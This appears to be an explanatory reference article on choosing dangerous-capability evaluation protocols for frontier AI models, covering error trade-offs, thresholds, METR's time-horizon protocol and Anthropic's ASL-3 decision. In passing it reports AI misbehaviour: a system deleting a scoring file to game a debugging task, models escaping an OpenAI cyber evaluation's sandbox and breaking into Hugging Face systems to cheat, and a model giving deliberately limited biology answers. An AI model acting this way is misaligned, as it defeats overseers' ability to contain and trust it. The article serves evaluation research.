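# Choosing dangerous-capability evaluation protocols when their aims conflict

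## What an evaluation protocol fixes and why its aims conflict

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something that could cause severe harm. Most of the systems tested are frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models of their day, which can write text and code and operate software they are connected to. Evaluators mostly check whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, attack computer networks, or do AI research without people. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a description of industry practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, covers these areas and says that some developers also test whether a model can deceive its overseers.

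What a model can do is different from what it tends to do. Carter Musheno draws this distinction in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and argues that a model that faithfully obeys its user is still dangerous if the user wants to do harm and the model can help.

A developer can use an evaluation's results to decide whether to continue training a model, and whether to release it, withhold it, or release it with stronger safeguards, such as filters on harmful requests and tighter security around the model's files. A regulator may want to use them to decide who can have access. Several large developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have published frameworks that name in advance the capabilities they would not accept without such safeguards, and they use evaluations to find out whether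 a new model has any of those capabilities.

Evaluators can't safely test for a dangerous capability by letting the harm happen, so they use stand-in tasks that they believe require the same abilities. Examples include virology exam questions and capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Stand-ins differ in the resources they require and in the strength of the evidence they provide. A developer can compare a new model with an older one on automated question sets within days. Testing for a particular skill that experts regard as the bottleneck in an attack takes a few days to a couple of weeks. The most direct evidence available comes from simulating a large part of the attack with some volunteers who have the model's help and others who do not, but the Frontier Model Forum considers this too resource-intensive to repeat for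 every model.

Results on a proxy task can differ widely from results on the real task. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial of mid-2025 models, with 153 participants working in a laboratory, found no significant effect of AI help on completing the multi-step work. The two results are compatible, because a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, but someone who saw only the written protocols would be more alarmed than someone who saw only the laboratory results.

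Stand-ins can also mismeasure the skill they are supposed to isolate. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that must find a flaw in a piece of code. The model may remember the flaw if it appeared in the training data, or look it up if it didn't and the model has internet access. Evaluators can cut the connection, but real attackers have the internet, so the test would no longer resemble a realistic attack. The same paper describes a debugging task scored by comparing the system's output with a file. The system deleted the file, produced an empty output and earned a nearly perfect score.

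### The choices in a protocol

The protocol is the written procedure of an evaluation. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, it is "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". For a dangerous capability, the choices that matter most are these:

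- Which tasks the model faces, and how many. Variety guards against a result that hangs on one quirk of one task.
- How hard the evaluators work to draw out the model's best performance. This work goes by the name of elicitation. Evaluators rewrite prompts, add tools, train the model further on examples (fine-tuning) or allow repeated attempts. The network's guidance is to tune on one set of tasks and report results from another, typically 20 to 30% of the total, which the evaluators have not looked at while tuning.
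- How many runs to make, a run being one attempt by the model at one task, and how much text and computing the model may use in each (its token budget).
- What counts as success. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a model that gets 90% of a procedure right and stumbles at the last step scores zero. That may suit a worry about models acting alone. It suits a worry about models helping a human attacker much less well, since the attacker could perhaps supply the last step.
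- The cut-off, which is the test score at which the evaluation counts as positive.
- What follows from each result: release, further testing, new safeguards, a halt.

The network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so it omits most of what concerns the cut-off and the response. A release decision needs both, because without them evaluators have only a measurement, and anyone who dislikes the result can dispute its meaning afterwards. Gekker and colleagues therefore want the dangerous level agreed while the evaluation is being designed, when disagreement does the least damage.

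That dangerous level is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. For instance, a model might reach it when it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. The threshold is easily confused with the cut-off, which is a score on a task, such as two successes in ten runs at a laboratory-planning exercise. The cut-off stands in for the threshold, just as the task stands in for the harm, and it can be set too high or too low even when everyone applies it correctly.

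A test cut-off needs an argument linking it to a dangerous level of capability. One common argument takes human experts as the reference point. If a novice with the model's help still performs well below expert level, lack of expertise remains a bottleneck. This assumes, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. Evaluators may also set the cut-off well below the dangerous level, leaving a gap called a safety buffer. They do this because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, and a developer cannot test continuously during training, so a model that tests just below the dangerous level may exceed it some months later.

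### Two errors and a budget

An evaluation can miss a dangerous model and pass it as safe, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging an acceptable model as dangerous. After a miss, people make high-stakes decisions in the false belief that the model is safe. A test that is too strict leads to needless limits on a useful model and, as Gekker and colleagues add, may have lost credibility by the time a real danger appears. People also disagree about how much weight to give each error. Evaluators also have a budget, which has to cover computing, staff time and outside experts.

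An invented example shows how these aims conflict. Its figures come from the binomial formula for repeated trials, not from a published evaluation. In this example, an acceptable model succeeds in 5% of runs at a stand-in task and a dangerous model in 20%. The runs are independent, so the result of one does not affect the next.

One possible rule is to run the test ten times and raise the alarm if the model succeeds at least once. A dangerous model fails all ten runs with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so evaluators catch it about 89% of the time. An acceptable model fails all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so it sets off the alarm about 40% of the time. A developer using this rule would apply unnecessary safeguards or delays to about two in five of its acceptable models.

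The free remedy is to demand two successes. Models that succeed exactly once now pass. For an acceptable model the chance of exactly one success is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, about 0.315, and taking that away brings the false alarms down from 40% to 9%. But a dangerous model also succeeds exactly once fairly often, with probability 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, about 0.27, and the share of dangerous models caught drops from 89% to 62%. Moving the cut-off has bought fewer false alarms with more misses. Paying for 30 runs, with the alarm at four successes, gives a different picture:

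| Runs | Alarm at | Dangerous model caught | Dangerous model missed | Acceptable model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 success | 89% | 11% | 40% |
| 10 | 2 successes | 62% | 38% | 9% |
| 30 | 4 successes | 88% | 12% | 6% |

The longer test catches nearly as many dangerous models as the jumpy ten-run version, with about a seventh of the false alarms, and it beats the cautious ten-run version on both errors. It also costs three times as much. (With 30 runs and the alarm at three successes, the figures are 96% caught and 19% flagged, which is better than the jumpy version on both counts.)

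The other way to reduce both errors is to use a test on which dangerous and acceptable models perform more differently. Suppose better tasks or better elicitation raised the dangerous model's success rate to 50% and left the acceptable model's at 5%. Ten runs with the alarm set at three successes would then catch 95% of dangerous models and flag 1% of acceptable ones. That is better than the 30-run design and takes a third of the runs, though designing the better test also takes effort.

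Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about red-teaming, in which testers actively try to make a model misbehave. A procedure might draw harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failure would then be nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. If the procedure instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, even five failures in a row would be weaker evidence that a model is acceptable than the single failure was in the first case. The success rate against dangerous models is 90% in both cases, which is why Kaur objects to reporting that rate alone. Kaur notes that these rates are hypothetical. Measuring the real ones would require models already known to be dangerous or acceptable.

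The example also assumes that the runs are independent, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If all ten runs share a badly worded prompt or a broken tool, they tend to fail together, and ten failures may be little more informative than one. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) quantifies a related problem, in which several benchmarks tend to agree with one another. In its hypothetical case, a team has 500 saved versions of a model, of which 10 deserve release, and releases only those that pass all twelve of its benchmarks. The team can expect 0.4 wrongful releases if the correlation between the benchmarks is 0.2, but 4.3 if it is 0.4. The team never measured the correlation, so it could not tell from its results that the risk was higher. The case also includes a familiar trade-off. At the lower correlation, requiring only eleven passes out of twelve raises the share of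 deserving versions released from 62% to 86%, but it also raises the expected number of wrongful releases from 0.4 to 2.3.

### Aims beyond the error rates

People want more from a protocol than few misses, few false alarms and low cost. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests frontier models, drafted an example protocol for risks from autonomous systems and listed its goals. The protocol should avoid excessive caution but still meaningfully bound the risk of catastrophe. A small team should be able to complete it in about a month on a few million dollars. Developers should be able to commit to it in advance and assess the outcome with as little subjective judgement as possible, so that society can oversee the process. It is hard to meet all of these goals fully in one month.

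Speed favours automated tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, presents them as a tool for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but warns that they cannot meet every objective. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also worries that evaluators who have decided to automate the scoring will drift towards testing whatever a machine can score, and away from the ability they set out to measure.

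To keep an evaluation objective, some developers register their questions, scoring rules and planned analysis before they begin, which stops them from adjusting the criteria to fit the result. The Frontier Model Forum thinks this is sometimes undesirable, because evaluators in such a new field often discover a test's flaws only while running it. A team that finds a flaw midway can keep to the plan and objectively measure the wrong thing, or change the plan and then have to persuade others that the change was a repair.

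Making a test easy for outsiders to check conflicts with keeping its tasks secret. Outsiders can repeat a test most easily when its tasks are public, but public tasks end up in training data, and a high score may then show only that the model memorized them. Private tasks avoid this problem, but the evaluator must then either ask outsiders to trust the results or give selected outsiders access to the tasks.

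Another aim is to keep the test itself safe. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. They reached the internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The test therefore did damage and made its own score unreliable, although the break-in was itself fairly good evidence of capability. CSIS concludes that safe tests should not reproduce real settings perfectly. That seems right, but it makes misses more likely, because a model may fail in a sealed, simplified environment at something it could do outside.

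No protocol can fully satisfy all of these aims, and there are four main views on which should give way. The first is that evaluators should give priority to avoiding misses and accept more false alarms, because overlooking a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. The Frontier Model Forum applies this reasoning when choosing models for further assessment. The second is that avoiding false alarms should come first, because an evaluation that keeps flagging acceptable models holds back useful ones and teaches people to ignore it. The third is that neither error has priority in general, so evaluators should decide how bad each error would be and set the cut-off based on that and on how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test. The fourth is that the case for a model's safety must rest mainly on something other than its test results, because, as *The 2026 Singapore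 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds, current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

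## Deriving a protocol from a stated safety goal

Whichever aim they put first, evaluators have to turn a goal stated in ordinary words, such as protecting a power grid from AI-assisted attackers, into a list of tasks and a number. Irregular, a company formerly named Pattern Labs that builds evaluations for governments and AI developers, recommends doing this in a fixed order. Its staff describe the order in the paper by Gekker and colleagues and in a shorter guide, Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*. Evaluators first name the decision that the results will inform, then describe the threat, identify the capabilities it requires, set the level at which those capabilities become dangerous, and finally write the tasks and scoring rules.

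### From a decision to a threshold

Gekker and colleagues illustrate the sequence with an imaginary official who must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system. The official worries that the system would enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. Specifying the decision reduces the work, because this official cares only about the coming year and one state. If that state has no nuclear plant, nobody needs to write a nuclear scenario.

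The next step is to write a threat model, which describes who might do harm and how. The official chooses insiders, developers who work at the infrastructure they might attack. Insiders can already program and know the target, so general programming and outside research on the target aren't worth testing. They may lack the ability to move from one machine to others on the same network while running malicious code, which security specialists call lateral movement. Irregular looks for critical capabilities like this among an attack's bottlenecks, its hardest parts, and the skills that would let an attacker work on a much larger scale.

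The next step is to set the capability threshold. In the example, the system reaches it if, in 10% of attempts, it can write code that enables lateral movement and does damage, such as by wiping a server. The official can have this tested against the security products that the state's infrastructure operators use. These choices largely determine the tasks, which need a practice network with those products installed. Some tasks should be easier versions, so that evaluators can also see how fast models are approaching the threshold.

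Most of these steps do follow from the one before. The 10% doesn't. Gekker and colleagues bring it in as a working assumption, and nothing about insiders or lateral movement favours 10% over 5% or 30%. An insider who can quietly try again might be dangerous at 5%, while one whom the first failure would expose might not be at 30%. (Some evaluators would derive the figure from the expected harm at each level, which needs estimates that the example does not supply.)

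Irregular asks that a threshold be convenient to measure, that it have a justifiable link to the threat, and that experts looking at the same results can mostly agree whether the model has crossed it. It considers the last requirement crucial, so it wants the level agreed at the design stage. Once the results are in, everyone knows which reading would let the release go ahead. Irregular also prefers defining thresholds by capability rather than by level of risk, because the link between the two is complicated and experts should argue about it before they see any scores.

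Events in November 2026 illustrate the problem. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the assessment with the policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community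 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The data allow a speed-up of either 1.5 or 2.8 times, which are quite different rates to call dramatic.

### How much the tasks have to prove

Irregular's sequence does not specify how realistic the tasks must be. In the practice the Frontier Model Forum describes, the required realism depends on how close a model seems to be to the threshold. For a model well behind the frontier, developers compare its benchmark scores with those of an earlier model. This comparison can support a release if the new model is weaker than one that was acceptable without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as one that safeguards made acceptable and gets the same safeguards. In both cases, the developer does not need to know exactly at what capability level the danger begins.

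This works less well near the threshold, where a small gain in benchmark score could mean meaningful progress towards a dangerous capability. Developers then test for the bottleneck, so the result depends on how accurately experts have described the attack. The Forum points out that if experts agree that the bottleneck for a biological attack is thinking up a new threat, a model with poor ideas would pass the test but could still help in ways the test didn't cover. Attackers could also combine two models, one good at ideas and one at execution, to get past bottlenecks that neither could overcome alone.

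Simulating a large part of the attack removes the need to guess which step matters. It can also help developers set cut-offs for cheaper tests, because they can check which bottleneck scores went with success in the simulation. However, the Forum knows of no agreed method for turning simulation results into a probability of harm. One approach combines the measured benefit of AI help with the number of possible attackers, how likely they are to try, and their chance of success in real conditions. All of these are guesses to some degree, and the simulation removes some real obstacles because its organisers give volunteers a goal, a laboratory and materials. The cheaper tests rely on more assumptions, which someone has to defend when the results come in.

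### METR's example protocol

METR's example protocol of March 2024 takes the derivation much further than either of these accounts, specifying numbers of runs, budgets and a score. METR labelled the protocol and its companion resources version 0.1 and "an early working draft", so judging it as a finished standard would be unfair. It is useful here because METR gave a reason for nearly every number.

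The threat is an AI system that can carry out substantial harmful tasks from start to finish without a human as the bottleneck. A human may still start it, for instance by stealing the model's files and giving it instructions. This choice of threat determines what the protocol will miss. METR says that a model that is extraordinarily persuasive but poor at using computers could be very dangerous without reaching any of the thresholds.

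METR wanted a continuous score as well as low cost, bounded risk and outside checking. Unlike a single pass-or-fail line, a continuous score would let developers see how close they were to needing new safeguards and forecast when they would need them.

The bound on risk explains the rule for repeated runs. Suppose a developer's case for safety requires 95% confidence that the model is below the cut-off. Evaluators run every task once and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the score. If the whole interval lies below the cut-off, the model passes. Otherwise, they can run all the tasks again and recalculate, or stop and treat the model as above the cut-off. Remaining uncertainty therefore counts against the model, which gives a developer that wants to release it a reason to pay for more runs. METR also requires a correction for early stopping, because someone who checks after every round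 and stops at the first favourable interval has several chances to get one by luck.

METR argues that a 95% standard can serve a goal of keeping catastrophic risk below 1%, because a model above the cut-off is far from certain to cause a catastrophe, and one that tests below it by chance is probably only just above it in true capability. METR also thought that most of the uncertainty was about whether the cut-off was in the right place, which moving from 95% to 99% would not reduce. A developer could just as well set a lower cut-off and accept a wider margin of statistical error.

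The bound also has to hold after the test, so METR adjusts the measured score by a safety buffer before comparing it with the cut-off. The size of the buffer depends on the decision. A developer about to train a larger model has to allow for what that model could do, while one about to publish a model's files has to allow for fine-tuning by anyone who downloads them. METR published a short research report alongside the protocol to help evaluators choose the buffer.

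The token budget is a compromise between cost and coverage of threats. METR lets a model spend at least twice what it would cost to pay a human for the same task. A model that fails on that budget probably can't compete with human labour, which rules out threats in which AI agents must earn enough to cover their own costs. METR conceded that success at twenty times the human cost could still be worrying. It also chose this budget because agents in 2024 generally did not make good use of much larger ones.

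That second reason may not last. In 2026 METR introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, in which six models, with up to $10,000 per run, tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers have competed since 2024. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The trial covered only one task, and METR's estimate of the human cost, about $2,500 for each 1%, is very uncertain. But if newer models do use money more effectively, a budget that was generous for a 2024 model could cut off a later one while it was still making progress.

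To make the results checkable, METR wanted the tasks, scoring and responses specified in advance. Evaluators also read the records of unsuccessful runs to check whether a broken tool or an ambiguous instruction had caused the failure. METR gave less priority to keeping tasks secret than one might expect. A developer that wants a low score doesn't need to see the tasks, because most models do badly at long autonomous tasks until someone prepares them. An outside checker therefore has to examine both the scores and how hard the developer tried to raise them.

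### Turning successes into hours

METR's continuous score, which it calls the horizon, is a length of time. METR sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a human. Tasks at level *n* take between 4ⁿ and 4ⁿ⁺¹ minutes, so level 0 tasks take one to four minutes and each further level covers tasks about four times as long. One task at level 6, the highest level, is to find a weakness in a network and write a program that spreads through it.

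Evaluators average the runs of each task to get its success rate, then average the tasks within each level. They add up the seven averages to get a total, L, and convert it to hours with the formula H = 4^L / 60. METR illustrates this with invented models, two of which appear here:

| Level | Time a human needs | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 0.94 | 0.7 |
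| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total L | | 3.34 | 3.7 |
| Horizon H | | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours |

For model A the total is 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.34. Four to the power 3.34 is about 103, so the horizon is about 103 minutes, or 1.7 hours. The formula also gives the right horizon for a model that completes every task of up to 64 minutes and none longer. That model would score 1 on the first three levels and 0 on the rest, for a total of 3, and 4³ is 64. For models without such a sharp cutoff, the horizon is the length at which failures on shorter tasks balance successes on longer ones.

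Each level carries the same weight however many tasks it contains. METR can therefore add tasks without systematically shifting the score, and developers don't have to rewrite their commitments each time the test grows. The disadvantage is that a rise in success from 0 to 10% counts the same as a rise from 70 to 80%, though METR thought the first should count for more. Either rise lengthens the horizon by about 15%, a figure calculated from the formula for this reference, not published by METR.

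Model B shows how the total can mislead. It completes a fifth of the month-long tasks, which is alarming, but its failures on short tasks lower its horizon to 2.8 hours. METR would treat this pattern as a red flag and assume the score was misleading, so someone has to check for the pattern before relying on the total.

METR chose averages over a rule that counts a capability as present if the model succeeds even once, because the threat requires reliability. A system that has to gather resources and resist being shut down must complete dozens of routine tasks in sequence. If it succeeded at each task 10% of the time, with no retries and each attempt independent of the others, it would complete six in a row once in a million tries (again a calculation for this reference). A rule based on one success would also give erratic results, and a developer could rerun the evaluation until it got the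 answer it wanted.

One success in many attempts may be enough to build a biological weapon, so for this task the protocol's notes suggest instead giving the model perhaps ten times the resources and letting it decide how to divide them among attempts. The goal determines the choice of protocol in this case, and evaluators who used the averaging rule for a weapons test would be measuring the wrong thing.

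### From a risk tolerance to one hour

To say what score is acceptable, METR needed a tolerable level of risk. As an example, it proposed that each developer should impose less than a 1% risk of catastrophe over its whole lifetime. METR thought this might require keeping the risk from the next few scale-ups, meaning the training of larger successors, below 0.1%. If every scale-up carried a 0.1% risk, ten of them would add up to about 1%. The limit also applies to each developer separately, so five developers that each reached it would together create a risk of about 4.9%, if their risks were independent. Both calculations were made for this report. METR did not endorse the 1% figure. It said that most industries tolerate far less risk and that the global community should have the chance to decide.

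Converting a 0.1% risk into a number of hours is hard because it requires an estimate of how likely a system with a given horizon is to cause a catastrophe. METR wrote that it had no general mapping it felt able to defend. As a cautious bound, it thought that if the horizon is below one hour, keeping the model, using it internally, releasing it, or training a successor with up to four times the effective compute would be unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk. METR did not calculate the one-hour threshold from the 0.1% figure, but set it low because it could not say where the danger began.

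Frontier models passed the one-hour bound long ago. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), with an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus. In May 2026, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* put Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours. METR's next update was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds "getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, The Information reported from that update that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week. If this second-hand account is right, the best models can complete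 tasks around forty times as long as the bound.

These figures come from different tasks and a later METR measure, the task length at which a fitted curve puts the model's success rate at 50%, so they are not values of H. But a change of formula is unlikely to account for a factor of forty. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam raises the more serious objection that data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest models manage far shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. He may be right about real work, but METR stated its bound in terms of test scores, and current models' scores are well beyond it.

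A time horizon below one hour offers some reassurance, but a longer one does not establish whether a model is safe or dangerous. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Even the low end exceeds an hour, yet METR judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement. It had previously concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose the risks in question, and it found no critical change in the new model's design, training incentives or ability to act. That judgement seems sensible, but it is closer to the Forum's comparison with earlier models than to the 2024 derivation. The 2024 protocol sets no second, higher threshold, so for today's models it provides a way to measure the horizon but no rule for what the result permits.

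### Where judgement comes back in

A stated goal determines much of a protocol's form, including which threats count, whether reliability or a single success matters, and which way to err when in doubt. It constrains the numbers much less. The 10%, the 95%, the doubled labour cost and the one hour could all have been different without contradicting the goals they serve.

The choice of tasks also affects the score. When METR (2026) changed the task set behind its later measure, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. If a developer had set a cut-off at a fixed number of hours, the test update alone could have moved its model across it. Despite its equal weights, the 2024 protocol was vulnerable to the same problem at the top of the scale, where its two hardest levels held only one or two tasks.

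Human time is a debatable scale. METR chose it because it is fairly objective and lets evaluators compare the cost of a model's work with the cost of a person's, but METR admits that it is not a great measure of danger or of difficulty for models. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's tasks are contrived, since a computer can score them all, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes. It also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. The first criticism suggests that horizons overstate what models could do in the world, which would make the one-hour threshold more cautious than it looks. The second is harder to correct for, because it puts the human times themselves in doubt.

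Developers' control over access and publication has also limited outside checking. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which was not a run of the 2024 protocol, had more access than most outsiders get, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. To keep information from competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them rested on redacted material, so readers know where the gaps are but cannot fill them. OpenAI likewise required review and approval of METR's post on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Careful protocol design can make outside checking possible but cannot guarantee it, because access of this kind is still at the companies' discretion, as Mother Jones points out.

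METR worried most about what happens after an alarm. Because it had set the threshold so low, it expected that an early alarm would often warrant a pause and a better, more targeted test rather than costly safeguards against a risk that might not exist. This saves money on false alarms, but it also means that a developer whose model has just failed one test may get to build the next. METR warned that developers might face intense pressure to design the new test to give the result they wanted, and would have ample opportunity to do so. It asked for scrutiny by independent experts and, where possible, the public, but left the procedure for later work.

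According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frontier developers separate the people who assess models from the people who build them, and some also separate the assessors from whoever makes the final decision. This gives some protection, but all of these people still work for the same employer. Irregular advises settling disputes at the design stage, and developers could apply that advice to revisions of the test as well. Before the first test, a developer could commit to who may write its replacement and to keeping the pause in force until outside experts have accepted the new test.

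## The case for avoiding missed capabilities first

Keeping a pause in force until outsiders accept a new test delays a developer and costs it money. People who put avoiding misses first think this is usually justified, because a developer can undo a false alarm but not a miss. A developer that wrongly flags an acceptable model can test again next month and lift the restrictions, but one that passes a dangerous model may learn of the mistake from an attack. If it has published the model's files by then, it cannot recall the copies.

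Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, score twelve developers' safety policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which became safer gradually by learning from accidents. They argue that some harms from AI, such as those from a biological weapon, could be irreversible or global, so nobody could count on having a chance to learn from them and prevent the next one.

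On this view, a model should be treated as dangerous when evaluators are unsure whether it is. METR follows this principle by treating an uncertain model as above the cut-off. Anthropic's safety policy similarly requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches a capability threshold and, as Anthropic explained in May 2025, for one that the company has not yet shown to be far enough below it.

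### Tests built to rule danger out

To prove that a model is safe, evaluators need tasks that any model dangerous in a particular way must be able to do. A model that can't do them isn't dangerous in that way, but if it can, evaluators have learned little except that they need to test further. The eyesight check for drivers works similarly. Someone who can't read a number plate across a car park shouldn't drive, but someone who can may still drive badly.

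Anthropic calls these rule-out evaluations in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports on the models' testing. It puts most of its tests in this category. A rule-in evaluation sets a higher bar, because the model must consistently succeed at something that would itself be worrying. It typically requires a trial with human volunteers.

The cybersecurity tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) show how evaluators choose such tasks. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering serious vulnerabilities, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or escape notice. It gave each skill a benchmark with a cut-off, which it calls a canary threshold. Passing all three is "necessary but not sufficient" for a rating of High, the level at which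 OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards.

A model could meet OpenAI's definition of High in cybersecurity without passing all three tests that OpenAI treats as necessary. The definition covers models that automate either whole attacks or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities. A model could be excellent at the second but too erratic to pass the consistency test, and a patient criminal could supply the consistency. OpenAI can point out that past incidents of both kinds needed all three skills, but that doesn't show that the model must supply all three. Requiring three passes also gives evaluators three chances to clear a dangerous model by mistake. If such a model passes each test 95% of the time, independently, it fails at least one of them 14% of the time (a calculation for this reference, not an OpenAI figure). Someone whose main concern is missing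 dangerous capabilities should probably treat a pass on any one of the tests as a warning and accept the extra false alarms.

A dangerous model can also fail a test for reasons other than lack of ability. GPT-5.2-thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, refused or gave deliberately limited answers to 30% of the questions in one biology set, which made it look weaker than it was. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Where it can, Anthropic tests a version of the model without its safeguards.

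### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards without having established that the model needed them. These safeguards are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan described the worry as a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, making a much more destructive weapon.

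In the most direct test, a planning trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet-only group an average score of 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. The table lists these gains alongside three other biology results and the thresholds Anthropic had set for them.

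| Test | Anthropic's lines | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, gain over internet only | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant from 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | Ruled out below 0.50, ruled in above 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2, success within five attempts | Ruled out below 0.50, ruled in above 0.80 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Weapons questions answered at expert level | Concern from 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

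Opus 4's gain in the planning trial was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, so a literal reading would have cleared it. Anthropic judged the result too close. With groups this small that was reasonable: if the internet-only group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, well within the stated ±13 points, the same Opus 4 score would have meant a gain of 3.15 times. A fivefold gain over 25%, on the other hand, would need a score of 125%, so as a ratio the trial could never have reached the upper line. (Both figures are calculations for this reference.)

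Other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 exceeded the upper threshold on one virology task but did slightly worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the weapons questions. Every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical error. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also mistakes that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, though it did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level, which concerns help to state weapons programmes.

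Anthropic did not treat every doubt as danger. It released Sonnet 4 without ASL-3, although both of the model's virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's own rule calls for more evaluation. It based this decision on the smaller gain in the planning trial and on the view of specialists who found Sonnet 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. A developer could hardly do otherwise, since some test will nearly always leave room for doubt. The principle therefore needs a rule for how much doubt is enough to treat a model as dangerous, and Anthropic relied on an overall judgement.

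The precaution had drawbacks. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers as they pass and block a narrow range of biological information. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that some requests would inevitably be blocked by mistake, but that this should affect little of its traffic, and describes the extra computing as moderate. Anthropic also offered exemptions to vetted organisations. In return, it could build and debug the safeguards before it needed them, which was useful whether or not Opus 4 was dangerous. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to do this work without waiting for Opus 4's results.

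A common objection to such tests is that models soon pass all of them. Human experts average 22.1% on a set of virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and even Sonnet 3.7 beat that. Anthropic also had a programming task meant to rule out the ability to do software jobs that take two to eight hours, with a cut-off of success in 20% of runs. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 runs and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, and Anthropic declared the task "no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation". A test that every model passes is useless as evidence, and critics conclude that developers need harder ones.

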